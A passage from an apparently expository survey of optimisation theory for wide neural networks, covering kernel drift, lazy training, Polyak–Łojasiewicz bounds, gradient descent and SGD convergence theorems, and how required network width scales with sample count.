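| 10¹³ | 2.0·10⁻⁴ | 1.6·10⁻⁴ | 0.005 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.4·10⁻⁵ | 5.1·10⁻⁵ | 0.0016 |

At a width of 10¹³, about 1.6 billion neurons could flip for any one input, but they make up only 0.016% of the network. The random error in the initial kernel is of order 10⁻⁵ and hardly matters. The proof works at this width, and the smallest width at which it works is about 2·10¹². Below that, it gives no guarantee, although training may still succeed.

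The drift column does not use the original accounting of Du and colleagues, which sums the changes over all 256 entries and would give 0.083 at a width of 10¹³, which is too large. Their use of Markov's inequality increases the required width further, and with their constants a failure probability of 1% would require a width of about 4·10¹⁸.

The table instead uses a refinement from *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019). The paper bounds the drift by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is n times smaller than the sum of the entries when they all have similar size. It also uses the independence of the starting weights, which makes a large excess of near-boundary neurons exponentially unlikely. The resulting bound on the drift is 3nR, about 0.0097 at a width of 10¹³, and it fails with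 probability at most n²·exp(−mR/10), which is effectively zero here. The same argument improves the general width requirement, including its dependence on n.

Du and colleagues also tested the mechanism in an experiment. They drew 1,000 random inputs from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, gave them random Gaussian labels, and ran 100 steps of gradient descent at several widths. In wider networks, a smaller share of the activation patterns changed, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. The error also fell faster, although the convergence rate in the theorem does not depend on the width m. Du and colleagues suggest that H(t) is more stable in wider networks, so its smallest eigenvalue stays larger. Jacot and colleagues had observed the opposite in their own setting, where narrower networks converged faster.

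### Lazy training depends on scale

The common name for this behaviour, lazy training, comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018). Any smooth model has a linear approximation around its starting weights, and the two follow nearly the same path at the beginning of training. Training is lazy when the paths stay close until training stops.

They derive a criterion by comparing two effects of one small gradient step. The step reduces the loss by a certain fraction, and it changes J, the matrix of derivatives of the predictions, by another fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than J changes. For the squared loss, this holds when

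‖u(0) − y‖ · ‖D²u‖ / ‖J‖² is much smaller than 1,

where D²u contains the second derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. The quantity is small when the model is nearly linear, when its predictions respond strongly to the weights, or when it starts close to the labels.

For a smooth network with one hidden layer whose output is multiplied by α(m) instead of 1/√m, the expected value of this quantity is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). If α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the width m grows, so wide networks must become lazy. If α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays of order one, and the neurons can move substantially at any width.

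The cause is therefore the large scale of the output, and width is one way to obtain it. If a smooth model's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large constant makes training lazy, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the labels. Chizat and colleagues prove that such a model converges exponentially if J has n independent rows at the start and the constant is large enough. They illustrate the effect by training both layers of a network with only 20 ReLU neurons on 15 data points in the plane. With small starting weights, the neurons turned towards the directions of the three neurons that had generated the labels, but with large starting weights they hardly moved. The training loss came close to zero in both cases, but in higher-dimensional tests the lazy networks predicted new data worse.

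Their theorem requires a smooth model. They do not claim to improve on the convergence results for ReLU, where much of the work is handling the points where the model is not differentiable.

### Smooth activations

With a smooth activation σ, such as tanh, no neuron switches abruptly, and the flip count is unnecessary. The entries of the hidden-layer kernel become

H_ij = x_i·x_j × the average over r of σ′(w_r·x_i) σ′(w_r·x_j).

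If the slope σ′ is at most M′ in size and changes by at most L per unit of its argument, a neuron that moves by R changes each factor by at most LR. Every entry of H therefore changes by at most 2M′LR. For tanh, M′ is 1 and L is below 1, so this bound is at most 2R, compared with an expected 1.6R for ReLU.

Smoothness makes little difference to the size of the drift in this estimate, because a few ReLU neurons changing their derivative completely has about the same average effect as all tanh neurons changing theirs slightly. The advantage of a smooth activation is that the bound holds for any starting weights, so randomness matters only for the initial kernel.

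### The eigenvalue bound as a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The decay of the error has a second formulation, in terms of the loss and its gradient. The gradient of L is Jᵀ(u − y), and H = JJᵀ, so

‖∇L‖² = (u − y)ᵀ H (u − y) ≥ λ_min(H) ‖u − y‖² = 2 λ_min(H) · L.

While the smallest eigenvalue λ_min(H) is at least λ0/2, the squared gradient norm ‖∇L‖² is at least λ0 times the loss. This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, and it rules out stationary points with a positive loss. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so L(t) ≤ exp(−λ0 t) L(0), as before.

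The PL inequality also limits how far the weights travel in total. It implies that √L falls by at least (√λ0)/2 for every unit of distance they move, so their path is at most 2√(L(0)/λ0) long. In the example with 16 inputs, L(0) = 8 and the path is at most about 25 long. By comparison, in dimension 8, the starting weight matrix of a network with 10¹³ neurons has a Frobenius norm of about 9 million.

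For ReLU, this bound on the total distance cannot replace the bound on each neuron. Even with a small total, the neurons that start nearest their boundaries could flip, because each needs to move only a little. The share of flipped neurons could then fall only like m^(−1/3), compared with m^(−1/2) when no single neuron can travel far.

With smooth activations, the total distance the weights move is enough to bound the change in J. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove that the PL inequality holds throughout a ball around the initial weights if the kernel is well conditioned at the centre and the second derivatives of the predictions are small inside the ball. In a wide network these second derivatives are of order 1/√m. When only the hidden layer is trained, this is because each prediction is a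 sum of terms that involve one neuron each, so the matrix of second derivatives splits into separate blocks, each with a factor of 1/√m. In the example, J therefore changes by at most a constant times 25/√m over the whole path.

Liu and colleagues argue that convexity is the wrong notion for such problems. When a network has more weights than examples, the weights that fit the data perfectly typically form a curved surface, whereas the minimizers of a convex function form a convex set. A smooth network's loss is therefore generally non-convex even arbitrarily close to a perfect fit. The frozen ReLU network is a special case because its loss is convex as long as no neuron switches on or off.

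The PL inequality cannot hold everywhere, because where all neurons are off for every example, the gradient is zero but the loss may not be. Liu and colleagues show that if H has a zero eigenvalue at some point, the inequality fails there for some choice of labels. A guarantee for arbitrary labels therefore needs the smallest eigenvalue of H to stay positive along the whole path.

More recent work uses the inequality locally. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) applies it on a ball around a wide network's random initial weights to study gradient flow with added noise over a finite time. *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) considers a region of radius r around the initial weights of a network of any depth. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is λ0 at the initial weights and the kernel changes by at most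 K per unit of distance, the PL inequality holds on the region with constant λ0 − Kr, provided this is positive.

Their convergence theorem for fixed step sizes assumes that the weights stay inside the region, whereas the first-exit argument proves it. This assumption makes the theorem easier to apply to a network whose path one can measure, but one cannot use the theorem to predict beforehand that training will succeed.

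Aich and colleagues measured these quantities in a network with four hidden layers of 512 smooth neurons, trained to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart. On a sample of 100 inputs, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue fell from 0.079 to 0.062, almost entirely within the first 15 of 250 steps. The ratio in the PL inequality stayed above 6.87 between steps 20 and 200, more than a hundred times the constant of 0.06 they take from the kernel. The real gap is larger because their kernel includes a factor of 1/n, and adding examples can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of the unscaled matrix. The constant for all 11,982 training images is therefore at most about 0.0005. The final loss was 0.049, so the run does not demonstrate zero training error.

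Width alone did not keep the hidden weights near their initial values. At the same step size, the weights of a network of width 1,024 moved a distance of 1.87, about ten times as far as those of a network of width 512. Halving the step size reduced the wider network's distance to 0.158.

### A machine-checked version

The full proof combines results on random matrices, differential equations and eigenvalues, whose assumptions and constants have to fit together. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) published a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Zhu developed the code with AI assistance under human supervision. The theorem resembles that of Du and colleagues but covers a different network.

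| | Du and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | tanh, or another bounded smooth function whose slope is bounded and does not change abruptly |
| Trained weights | Hidden layer (a second theorem covers both layers) | Both layers, with frozen biases |
| Starting output | Random | Exactly zero, through paired neurons |
| Training | Gradient flow and gradient descent | Gradient flow |
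| Bound on the squared residual | exp(−λ0 t) times its initial value | exp(−λ0 t/2) times its initial value |
| Width | Order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), constant unspecified | Explicit, of order n⁴/λ0⁴ for labels of order one |

In Zhu's theorem, λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel for both layers together. The only substantial assumption about the data is that λ0 is positive. Earlier work proved this for tanh with Gaussian weights, zero biases and inputs no two of which are parallel, but the Lean code assumes it. The code does prove that the gradient flow exists and is unique, which informal treatments usually assume. The theorem does not cover ReLU, so the flip-counting argument remains unchecked.

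The circular part of the argument was completed last. An early version of the code assumed that the kernel starts well conditioned and stays near its initial value. The version Zhu submitted for review still assumed the bound on how far each neuron moves, which the final version derives by a first-exit argument.

Formalisation also showed that the estimate of the starting kernel was loose. The standard calculation bounds the variance of a sum of random matrices by the number of matrices times the square of the largest possible norm. Lean's version of the inequality takes the variance bound as a separate input, so Zhu could use a sharper classical bound instead. For 16 inputs in dimension 8 and a tolerated error of 0.3, this reduced the estimated width for this step from about 400,000 neurons to about 9,000. The theorem needs a much smaller error, and Zhu has not yet used the sharper bound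 in it.

The size of the network's second derivative depends on how one measures distance between weight settings. If distance is the largest move of any neuron, the second derivative is of order √m, because all m neurons can move by one unit at once. In Euclidean distance it is of order 1/√m. Zhu concludes that, with the largest-move measure, the usual estimate of the gap between the network and its linear approximation fails when the only known bound on the movement is of order one. The estimate does work with the theorem's own bound, under which each neuron moves by order 1/√m, because √m times the square of 1/√m is 1/√m.

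Zhu's explicit conditions give numerical values for the required width when the failure probability is 1% and the labels have size one. The values of λ0 are numerical estimates from ten random draws of the inputs.

| Inputs | λ0 | Width for the starting kernel | Width for kernel drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in dimension 8 | 0.048 to 0.066 | 1.8·10⁸ to 2.7·10⁸ | 2.5·10¹⁵ to 5.4·10¹⁵ |
| 32 in dimension 16 | 0.054 to 0.086 | 3.9·10⁸ to 9.0·10⁸ | 1.0·10¹⁶ to 5.5·10¹⁶ |

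By the parameter count, two hidden neurons could be enough for 16 inputs in dimension 8. The theorem asks for more than 10¹⁵.

The worked example for ReLU, with nearly the same n and λ0, needed only about 2·10¹² neurons, and the difference comes from constants. Zhu's bound on the movement of a neuron is six times larger, partly because both layers move and partly because the theorem guarantees a slower decay. The bound on how much the kernel changes per unit of movement is nearly nine times larger. The product of these factors is about 53, and the required width grows with its square, so it is roughly 2,800 times larger.

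## From continuous training to gradient steps and single-sample SGD

Gradient flow is an idealisation, since a computer takes steps of finite length. Single-sample SGD also computes each step from only one example. Either difference can increase the error where gradient flow would decrease it, so the proof has to show that these increases stay small or cancel on average.

### What a finite step adds

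Suppose first that the kernel is a fixed matrix K, as if no neuron ever switched on or off. Under gradient descent, the residual r = u − y then follows

r(k+1) = (I − ηK) r(k).

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, start from this recursion, which is exact for linear regression. The squared error changes as follows:

‖r(k+1)‖² = ‖r(k)‖² − 2η r(k)ᵀK r(k) + η² ‖K r(k)‖².

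The term with η is the progress that gradient flow also makes. The term with η² is the overshoot, which appears because the errors change during the step while the update uses their values from the start.

In the earlier example with two inputs at 60 degrees, K has eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3. A step of η = 2 multiplies the sum of the two errors by 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 and their difference by 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The sum changes sign because the predictions overshoot the labels, but the error still shrinks to a third of its size at every step. With η = 3.5, the sum is multiplied by −4/3 at every step and grows without limit. In general, gradient descent on a fixed kernel converges if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 3 here.

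That eigenvalue can be large. The eigenvalues of H∞ sum to n/2, and when the inputs are nearly identical, one of them accounts for almost all of that sum. All n examples then move the weights in the same direction, so the step size has to shrink like 1/n.

ReLU adds a second difficulty. The gradient reflects each neuron's state at the start of the step, but a neuron can switch on or off for some input partway through. The prediction on that input then changes by a different amount than the gradient implies.

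### The theorem for gradient descent

Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges at the same width as gradient flow if the step size η is at most a small constant times λ0/n². With probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, every step k satisfies

‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖u(0) − y‖².

Since the neurons now move in jumps, Du and colleagues replace the first-exit argument with induction. They assume that the bound holds up to step k and add up the lengths of all the steps through the next one. The sum is a geometric series, so no neuron has moved further than 4√n‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0). The step size cancels because smaller steps are more numerous. In a wide enough network this distance is less than R, the radius within which few neurons can switch, so the neurons stay within that radius both before and after the next step.

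For each input, they then separate the neurons that cannot switch within the radius R from the few that can. The first group responds exactly linearly to the step. For the second group a crude bound is enough, because ReLU never changes by more than its argument does. The result is

‖r(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + 2Cηn²R/δ + 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ + η²n²) ‖r(k)‖²,

where C is a constant. The two terms with R come from neurons that may switch. They are proportional to η, as the progress term is, so taking smaller steps does not reduce them relative to the progress. Only a smaller R does, and that requires a wider network. The overshoot term η²n² is the reverse case, since width does not reduce it but a smaller step does. If R is of order δλ0/n² and η is at most λ0/(4n²), the switching terms and the overshoot each use up at most a quarter of the progress ηλ0, which leaves the factor 1 − ηλ0/2.

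This step size is very conservative. For the two inputs at 60 degrees it allows η = 1/48, and the bound guarantees that the squared error falls by 1/288 of its value in each step. On the fixed kernel, η = 2 cuts the squared error to a ninth in each step. The bound is loose because the proof combines the largest possible overshoot with the slowest possible progress. With a fixed kernel these cannot occur together, since the directions that overshoot most also converge fastest.

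The general theory of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi avoids this loss. It assumes that, in a ball around the starting weights, the eigenvalues of the kernel lie between α² and β² and that the derivative matrix J changes slowly enough. The step size can then be 1/(2β²), with no factor for the smallest eigenvalue, and each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − α²/(4β²). They also control the movement of the weights with a single inequality,

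(α/4) ‖W(k) − W(0)‖ + ‖r(k)‖ ≤ ‖r(0)‖,

so the weights can be a distance D from their start only if the error has fallen by at least αD/4. Gradient descent therefore ends at a perfect fit that is at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest one.

For ReLU, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi handle neurons that switch within a step by averaging J along the straight line between the old and new weights. The change in the predictions is exactly this average, J̄, times the change in the weights, so r(k+1) = (I − ηJ̄Jᵀ) r(k). A neuron that switches halfway through a step contributes half of its derivative to J̄. Convergence then follows if J̄ and J both stay close to the initial J. For inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², their theorem guarantees that the error falls to a fraction ε of the size of the labels in about (n/d)·log(1/ε) steps. Du and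 colleagues' bound is of order (n²/λ0²)·log(1/ε) steps.

### Why the noise of SGD fades

SGD normally needs a shrinking step size to converge. For example, if the data contain two copies of one input with the labels 0 and 1, the best prediction is ½, but at that point the gradient on either example still pushes the prediction towards 0 or 1. If each step moves the prediction a tenth of the way to the sampled label, it keeps fluctuating around ½ with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A smaller step reduces the fluctuation but slows the approach.

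A network that can fit every example does not have this problem. The gradient on example i is proportional to the error on that example, so at a perfect fit all n single-example gradients are zero and no draw changes the weights. The squared length of the gradient on example i is r_i²H_ii, and H_ii is at most 1 because it is the share of neurons that are on for x_i. The average squared length over the examples is therefore at most ‖r‖²/n, so the noise shrinks in proportion to the error.

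Optimisation theorists have studied this effect mostly for convex losses. *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* (2018) calls it "Automatic Variance Reduction" and bounds the gradient variance by a constant times the squared distance to the perfect fit. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) measures the noise by the average squared length of the sampled gradients at the solution. SGD with a constant step size converges geometrically if this quantity is zero, but if it is small and positive, the error stops falling at a small nonzero value.

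*The Power of Interpolation* (2017) proves an early theorem of this kind for batches of any size b. It uses the step size b/(β + λ(b − 1)), where, in this paragraph only, β bounds the curvature of each example's loss and λ bounds that of the average loss. The step can grow almost in proportion to the batch size until b is about β/λ, after which increasing the batch size helps little.

These theorems do not apply directly to a wide network because they assume that the average loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. An overparametrised network has more weights than examples, so even its linear approximation has directions in which the loss is flat. As with gradient flow, it helps to track the n predictions instead of the weights.

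### Single-sample steps with a fixed kernel

Take a fixed n-by-n kernel K with smallest eigenvalue λ, and let K_i be its i-th column. An SGD step on example i moves the weights against that example's gradient, which changes every prediction in proportion to its kernel entry with x_i:

r ← r − η r_i K_i.

The new squared error is

‖r‖² − 2η r_i (K_i·r) + η² r_i² ‖K_i‖².

SGD draws i uniformly, so the expected value is the average over the n examples. The middle term averages to −(2η/n) rᵀKr, which is at most −(2ηλ/n)‖r‖². The last term averages to at most (η²M/n)‖r‖², where M is the largest of the ‖K_i‖². Hence the expected squared error after the step is at most

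(1 − 2ηλ/n + η²M/n) ‖r‖².

If η ≤ λ/M, the last term cancels at most half of the progress, and the factor is at most 1 − ηλ/n. The same bound applies at every step, so after k steps the expected squared error is at most (1 − ηλ/n)^k times its initial value. The argument works with a constant step size because the last term contains r_i² and so shrinks with the error. If the sampled gradients did not vanish at the solution, that term would contain a constant that does not shrink, and the bound would level off.

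For the two inputs at 60 degrees,

K = [ 1/2 1/6 ; 1/6 1/2 ],

the smallest eigenvalue is 1/3, and both columns have squared length 1/4 + 1/36 = 5/18. The largest step size the condition allows is (1/3)/(5/18) = 1.2, and the factor is 1 − 1.2·(1/3)/2 = 0.8. On average the squared error falls by at least a fifth per step.

A single SGD step can increase the squared length of the residual even when the average over the possible draws decreases it. Start with the residual (1, −1), whose squared length is 2. If SGD draws the first example, the residual becomes (0.4, −1.2), with squared length 1.6. If it then draws the second example, the residual becomes (0.64, −0.48), with squared length 0.64. If it instead draws the first example again, the residual becomes (0.16, −1.28), and the squared length rises to 1.664 because improving the fit on the first example worsens the prediction on the second.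 The average of the two outcomes is 1.152, which is below 1.6.

### Larger steps and the distance to a perfect fit

Tracking a different quantity allows larger steps. In the fixed-kernel model the predictions are linear in the weights. Let w* be the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. One step on example i changes the squared distance to w* by exactly

−η(2 − ηK_ii) r_i².

For any η below 2/K_ii this is never positive, so no step moves the weights further from w*, even when it raises the training error. *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* gives a corresponding range for strongly convex losses, from zero to 2 divided by a curvature constant, with the best guarantee at the midpoint. In the two-input example K_ii is ½, so the range ends at 4 and the midpoint is 2. At η = 2 each step fits the sampled example exactly, and the expected squared distance to w*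 falls by at least a third per step. SGD with this step size is the randomized Kaczmarz method, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly picking one equation and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it.

The difference matters for large data sets. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², λ is roughly constant and ‖K_i‖² is of order n/d. The condition η ≤ λ/M then allows only step sizes of order d/n, so SGD needs about (n²/d)·log(1/ε) steps. The distance argument allows η = 2, and about n·log(1/ε) steps are enough, up to a logarithmic term, so the number of passes over the data barely grows with n.

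Both rates depend on λ, and a single pair of near-duplicates can make λ tiny. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove a bound that does not depend on λ. For smooth convex losses with no noise at the solution, the expected loss after T steps is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for every constant step size below 2/β, where β again bounds the curvature of each example's loss. For quadratic losses, including the fixed-kernel model, the logarithmic factors disappear. A geometric bound is eventually smaller than a 1/T bound, but when λ is tiny, the 1/T bound can be the smaller one for any realistic number of steps.

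### Keeping SGD close to its start

In a real network the kernel changes with the weights, so the calculation above holds only while the weights stay in a region where the kernel is well conditioned. Gradient descent lowers the error at every step, and the induction of Du and colleagues uses this to bound how far the weights move. SGD lowers the error only on average. There is a small chance of a run of unlucky draws, such as the same few examples over and over, which might carry the weights out of the region, where the bound on the next step no longer holds.

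Oymak and Soltanolkotabi therefore state their SGD theorem on an event E, a set of sequences of draws for which the weights never leave the region. The network has a smooth activation and a frozen output layer. Each step uses one randomly drawn example, and the width condition is the same as for full gradient descent. On E, the weights stay within a distance of order ν√n of their start, where ν ≥ 3 is a free parameter. The expected squared error, counting only the runs in E, shrinks by a constant factor per step. These expectations have a finite sum over all steps, so the error tends to zero in almost every run in E.

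The probability of E is at least about 1 − 4/ν. This bound has the form of a standard result about martingales, random sequences whose expected next value equals their current one. If a non-negative quantity does not rise on average, the probability that it ever exceeds ν times its starting value is at most 1/ν. A larger ν makes the guarantee more reliable but requires more training steps, because the step size in the theorem is proportional to 1/ν. A failure probability of 10% requires ν of about 40, and 1% requires ν of about 400 and ten times as many steps.

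For generic inputs with n ≥ d, the number of steps is of order (n²/d)·log(1/ε). This is about (n/d)·log(1/ε) passes over the data, the same as for gradient descent. The fixed-kernel condition η ≤ λ/M gives the same count, so this count is probably not the best possible. The distance argument suggests that SGD could need far fewer passes than gradient descent, but the theorem does not show this.

The proof uses the same ingredients as the one for gradient descent, plus a bound on the gradient of a single prediction. For unit-length inputs, the norm of this gradient is at most the maximum slope of the activation times the norm of the output weight vector. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi say that an analogous result holds for ReLU but do not write it out.

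### SGD on deeper ReLU networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, prove that SGD converges for ReLU networks with any number of layers L. They too train only hidden weights. A fixed random matrix maps each input to m neurons, L trained matrices of size m by m follow, and another fixed random matrix produces the prediction. With L = 1, the network has one trained layer before a frozen output layer, as in the model of Du and colleagues, but the trained layer receives the values of m random ReLU neurons instead of the raw inputs.

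They keep the output layer fixed partly to avoid accidentally proving a result about an easier problem. When all layers train together, some choices of scale make training behave as if only the last layer were trained, which is a convex problem. They say their results also extend to training all the layers.

The analysis assumes that any two inputs are at least δ apart and that every input has a last coordinate of 1/√2, which works like a random bias and excludes opposite inputs. If the width is at least a large polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, gradient descent and SGD both reach a squared loss of ε within poly(n, L, 1/δ) · log(1/ε) steps. For classification, they reach 100% training accuracy in polynomially many steps.

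Allen-Zhu and colleagues analyse the loss as a function of the weights. Near the random start, the loss is almost convex and "semi-smooth", which means that the gradient predicts the effect of a finite step well despite the kinks of ReLU. Since the network has many layers, they must also show that the effects of small weight changes do not grow exponentially through the layers. They did not try to keep the polynomials in their bounds small, and they attribute most of their size to a worst-case treatment of the kinks.

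### From a flow with kinks to SGD

Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, return to one hidden layer. They prove convergence for gradient flow, then reuse that analysis for SGD by showing that SGD with small steps stays close to the flow. Du and colleagues had used separate proofs for gradient flow and gradient descent.

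Polaczyk and Cyranka first define a continuous version of training that makes sense at the kinks of ReLU. They use Clarke's generalised derivative, a standard tool that allows ReLU every slope from 0 to 1 at zero. The weights then follow a differential inclusion, which requires only that their velocity belong to an allowed set, rather than an equation that fixes the velocity. Several paths may start from the same weights, so the convergence theorem has to cover all of them. Polaczyk and Cyranka show that a solution always exists and can continue until it leaves a given bounded region. If the network is wide enough, no solution leaves, and the loss decays exponentially for all time along each of them.

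The second step uses a 2022 theorem by Bianchi and colleagues. Over any fixed time interval, the SGD path stays uniformly close to some solution of the inclusion with a probability that tends to one as the step size tends to zero. To bring the loss below ε with high probability, one picks a time at which every solution has a loss below ε/2, then a step size small enough that the loss of SGD at that time exceeds the loss of a nearby solution by at most ε/2.

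The argument works for any batch size b. A batch gradient is on average b/n of the full gradient, so SGD needs n/b times as many steps to cover the same continuous time. It also extends to other losses and to deep ReLU networks, as long as one can prove that the continuous paths converge and stay in a bounded region.

The method works even if the noise does not vanish at a perfect fit, because with very small steps the weights hardly move while SGD draws many examples, so the noise averages out. The theorem gives no formula for the step size and shows only that there is a threshold η0 below which almost every step size works. This threshold depends on ε, since a smaller ε requires SGD to follow the flow more closely and for longer. Polaczyk and Cyranka describe the convergence as linear because, for a given step size η, their step count grows only with log(1/ε). But a smaller ε may require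 a smaller η, so the theorem does not bound the total number of steps by a multiple of log(1/ε). It also does not show that a single run with one fixed step size drives the error to zero.

Their main theorem is for training both layers, but in an appendix they adapt it to training only the hidden layer, for inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere and d between √n and n. The adapted theorem guarantees that SGD with small enough steps eventually brings the loss below any given ε, but does not specify how many steps this takes.

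Their experiments suggest that the kinks need this careful treatment. They trained networks on 200 random inputs, using all examples at every step and adding momentum, a term that carries over part of the previous step. At the end of training, many neurons were almost exactly on a switching boundary, with a weighted sum below 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. Such cases were about ten times as common when only the hidden layer was trained as when both layers were. Activation patterns also kept changing after the loss was close to zero. The approach Elkabetz and Cohen had used for linear networks requires a bounded second derivative along the path, so it would fail at such points.

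### What each theorem guarantees

| Result | Activation | Trained weights | Update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | Hidden layer | Full gradient | Error falls by a constant factor at every step, with η of order λ0/n² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Smooth | Hidden layer | One example | Expected squared error falls by a constant factor per step on an event of probability about 1 − 4/ν, with an explicit η |
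| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | Middle layers of a deep network | Full gradient or SGD | Loss ε after polynomially many steps times log(1/ε) |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka, hidden-layer version | ReLU | Hidden layer | Any batch size | Loss below any chosen ε, for small enough steps of unspecified size |

For the frozen ReLU network, the guarantee for full gradient descent is still the most complete, because it gives a step size, a rate and convergence to zero in the same run. Each SGD result lacks one of these features or changes the network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep ReLU and prove a rate, but they place a frozen random layer before the trained one. Polaczyk and Cyranka keep the exact network but do not give an explicit step size. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem is the most informative about how SGD behaves, since it gives a constant step size, a rate and a bound on how far the weights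 move, but as stated it applies only to smooth activations.

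## How wide the network must be for a given number of samples

Every guarantee so far requires a wide enough hidden layer. Judging by the parameter count, a ReLU network needs at least about n/d neurons to fit arbitrary labels on n samples of dimension d, while Du and colleagues' guarantee requires about n⁶. Later papers have greatly reduced the n⁶ requirement, mostly by making better use of the spread of the inputs.

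The papers make different assumptions about the data, so their bounds are hard to compare directly. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, translates several of them to one benchmark. In it, the n inputs are independent random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, n is larger than d but at most a fixed power of d, and the labels are arbitrary. Then λ0 is of constant order with very high probability, so powers of 1/λ0 can be ignored. The widths below also omit constant and logarithmic factors unless stated.

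The running example has n = 10,000 samples in d = 1,000 dimensions. A network with 10 neurons has as many hidden-layer weights as there are samples, but the theorem of Du and colleagues requires 10²⁴ neurons.

### Sharper norms bring n⁶ down to n⁴/d²

Song and Yang bound the kernel's drift in the Frobenius norm, which lets neurons move about n times further than the bound of Du and colleagues does. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so it falls from n⁶ to n⁴ for any data set with a constant λ0. The dependence on the failure probability δ improves from 1/δ³ to log³(n/δ).

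Song and Yang reduce the required width further when the inputs point in many directions. Each neuron moves along a sum of the inputs weighted by the errors, which form a vector r. Du and colleagues bound the length of this sum by √n‖r‖, but it gets that long only if all the inputs are nearly parallel. A better bound is ‖X‖·‖r‖, where X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and ‖X‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If all n inputs coincide, ‖X‖² = n. If they spread evenly over d dimensions, ‖X‖² is about n/d, which is 10 in the example instead of 10,000. The neurons then move less, and the required width falls by a factor of d. Razborov remarks that a closer look at the proof of Du and colleagues would give the same reduction there, to n⁶/d.

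Another factor of d comes from the kernel. Each entry H_ij contains the inner product x_i·x_j, which is only about 1/√d for two random inputs. Suppose a share p of the neurons switches on or off for each input. The diagonal entries of H then change by about p, but the off-diagonal entries change by about p/√d. The Frobenius norm of the change is therefore roughly pn/√d, rather than the cruder estimate of pn.

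Together these reductions give a width of n⁴/d², or 10¹⁰ in the example. Song and Yang state the theorem for any data set, in terms of two measured properties of the inputs, and Razborov worked out what it implies for random inputs.

Song and Yang also pose two open problems, which they credit to Yin Tat Lee. One is to prove convergence for ReLU when m is only slightly larger than n. The other is to prove it when m·d, the number of trained parameters, is only slightly larger than n.

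### What sets the exponents

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantees require n²/d neurons for smooth activations and n⁴/d³ for ReLU, again with only the hidden layer trained. These widths are for random inputs with n between d and a constant times d², and they follow from more general theorems.

Let J again be the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the hidden weights. Its smallest singular value at the start is about √λ0, and training converges as long as J changes by less than a fixed fraction of that value. The initial residual has length about √n, and the hidden weights together move a distance D of order √(n/λ0). The width therefore has to be large enough that moving the weights a distance D keeps the change in J below this threshold.

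With a smooth activation, J changes by at most a constant times ‖X‖·D/√m. Requiring this to be smaller than √λ0 gives

m ≥ C · n‖X‖²/λ0².

For random inputs, ‖X‖² is about n/d and the condition becomes m ≥ C·n²/d, or 100,000 neurons in the example. Equivalently, the number of trained weights, m·d, must be at least C·n². The theorem and the abstract both give this condition, but two sentences in the paper's discussion square the number of parameters instead of the number of samples. The constant C is not small. For softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, the explicit factor in the proof is at least 4,096.

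For ReLU, we need to count the neurons that switch on or off. Suppose s neurons switch for the input x_i. Only about mR neurons start within a distance R of the switching boundary, so at least half of the s neurons must have started at a distance of order s/m or more. Each of those moved at least that far, so their squared movements add up to at least order s³/m². This sum is at most D², so the share s/m of neurons that switch is at most about (D²/m)^(1/3), which is (n/m)^(1/3) for constant λ0.

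An inequality of Schur for entrywise products of matrices then limits the change in J to ‖X‖·√(s/m). Putting the pieces together gives

m ≥ C · n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴.

The sixth power comes from the kink in ReLU. The share of switching neurons shrinks only as the cube root of 1/m, so cutting it by a factor of 10 takes a network 1,000 times as wide. For random inputs the formula gives n⁴/d³, which is 10⁷ in the example. If nothing is known about how the inputs are spread, ‖X‖² can be as large as n, in which case the formula gives n⁴, as in Song and Yang.

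All of these exponents treat λ0 as a constant, which is a strong assumption. When the inputs are only known to be a distance δ apart, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's ReLU theorem requires a width of n⁹‖X‖⁶/δ⁴. This becomes n¹²/δ⁴ if the inputs are bunched around one direction, which is worse than n⁶. The exponent of n in a headline result can therefore be misleading for data that are not close to random.

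### Movement that switches neurons for one input is spent

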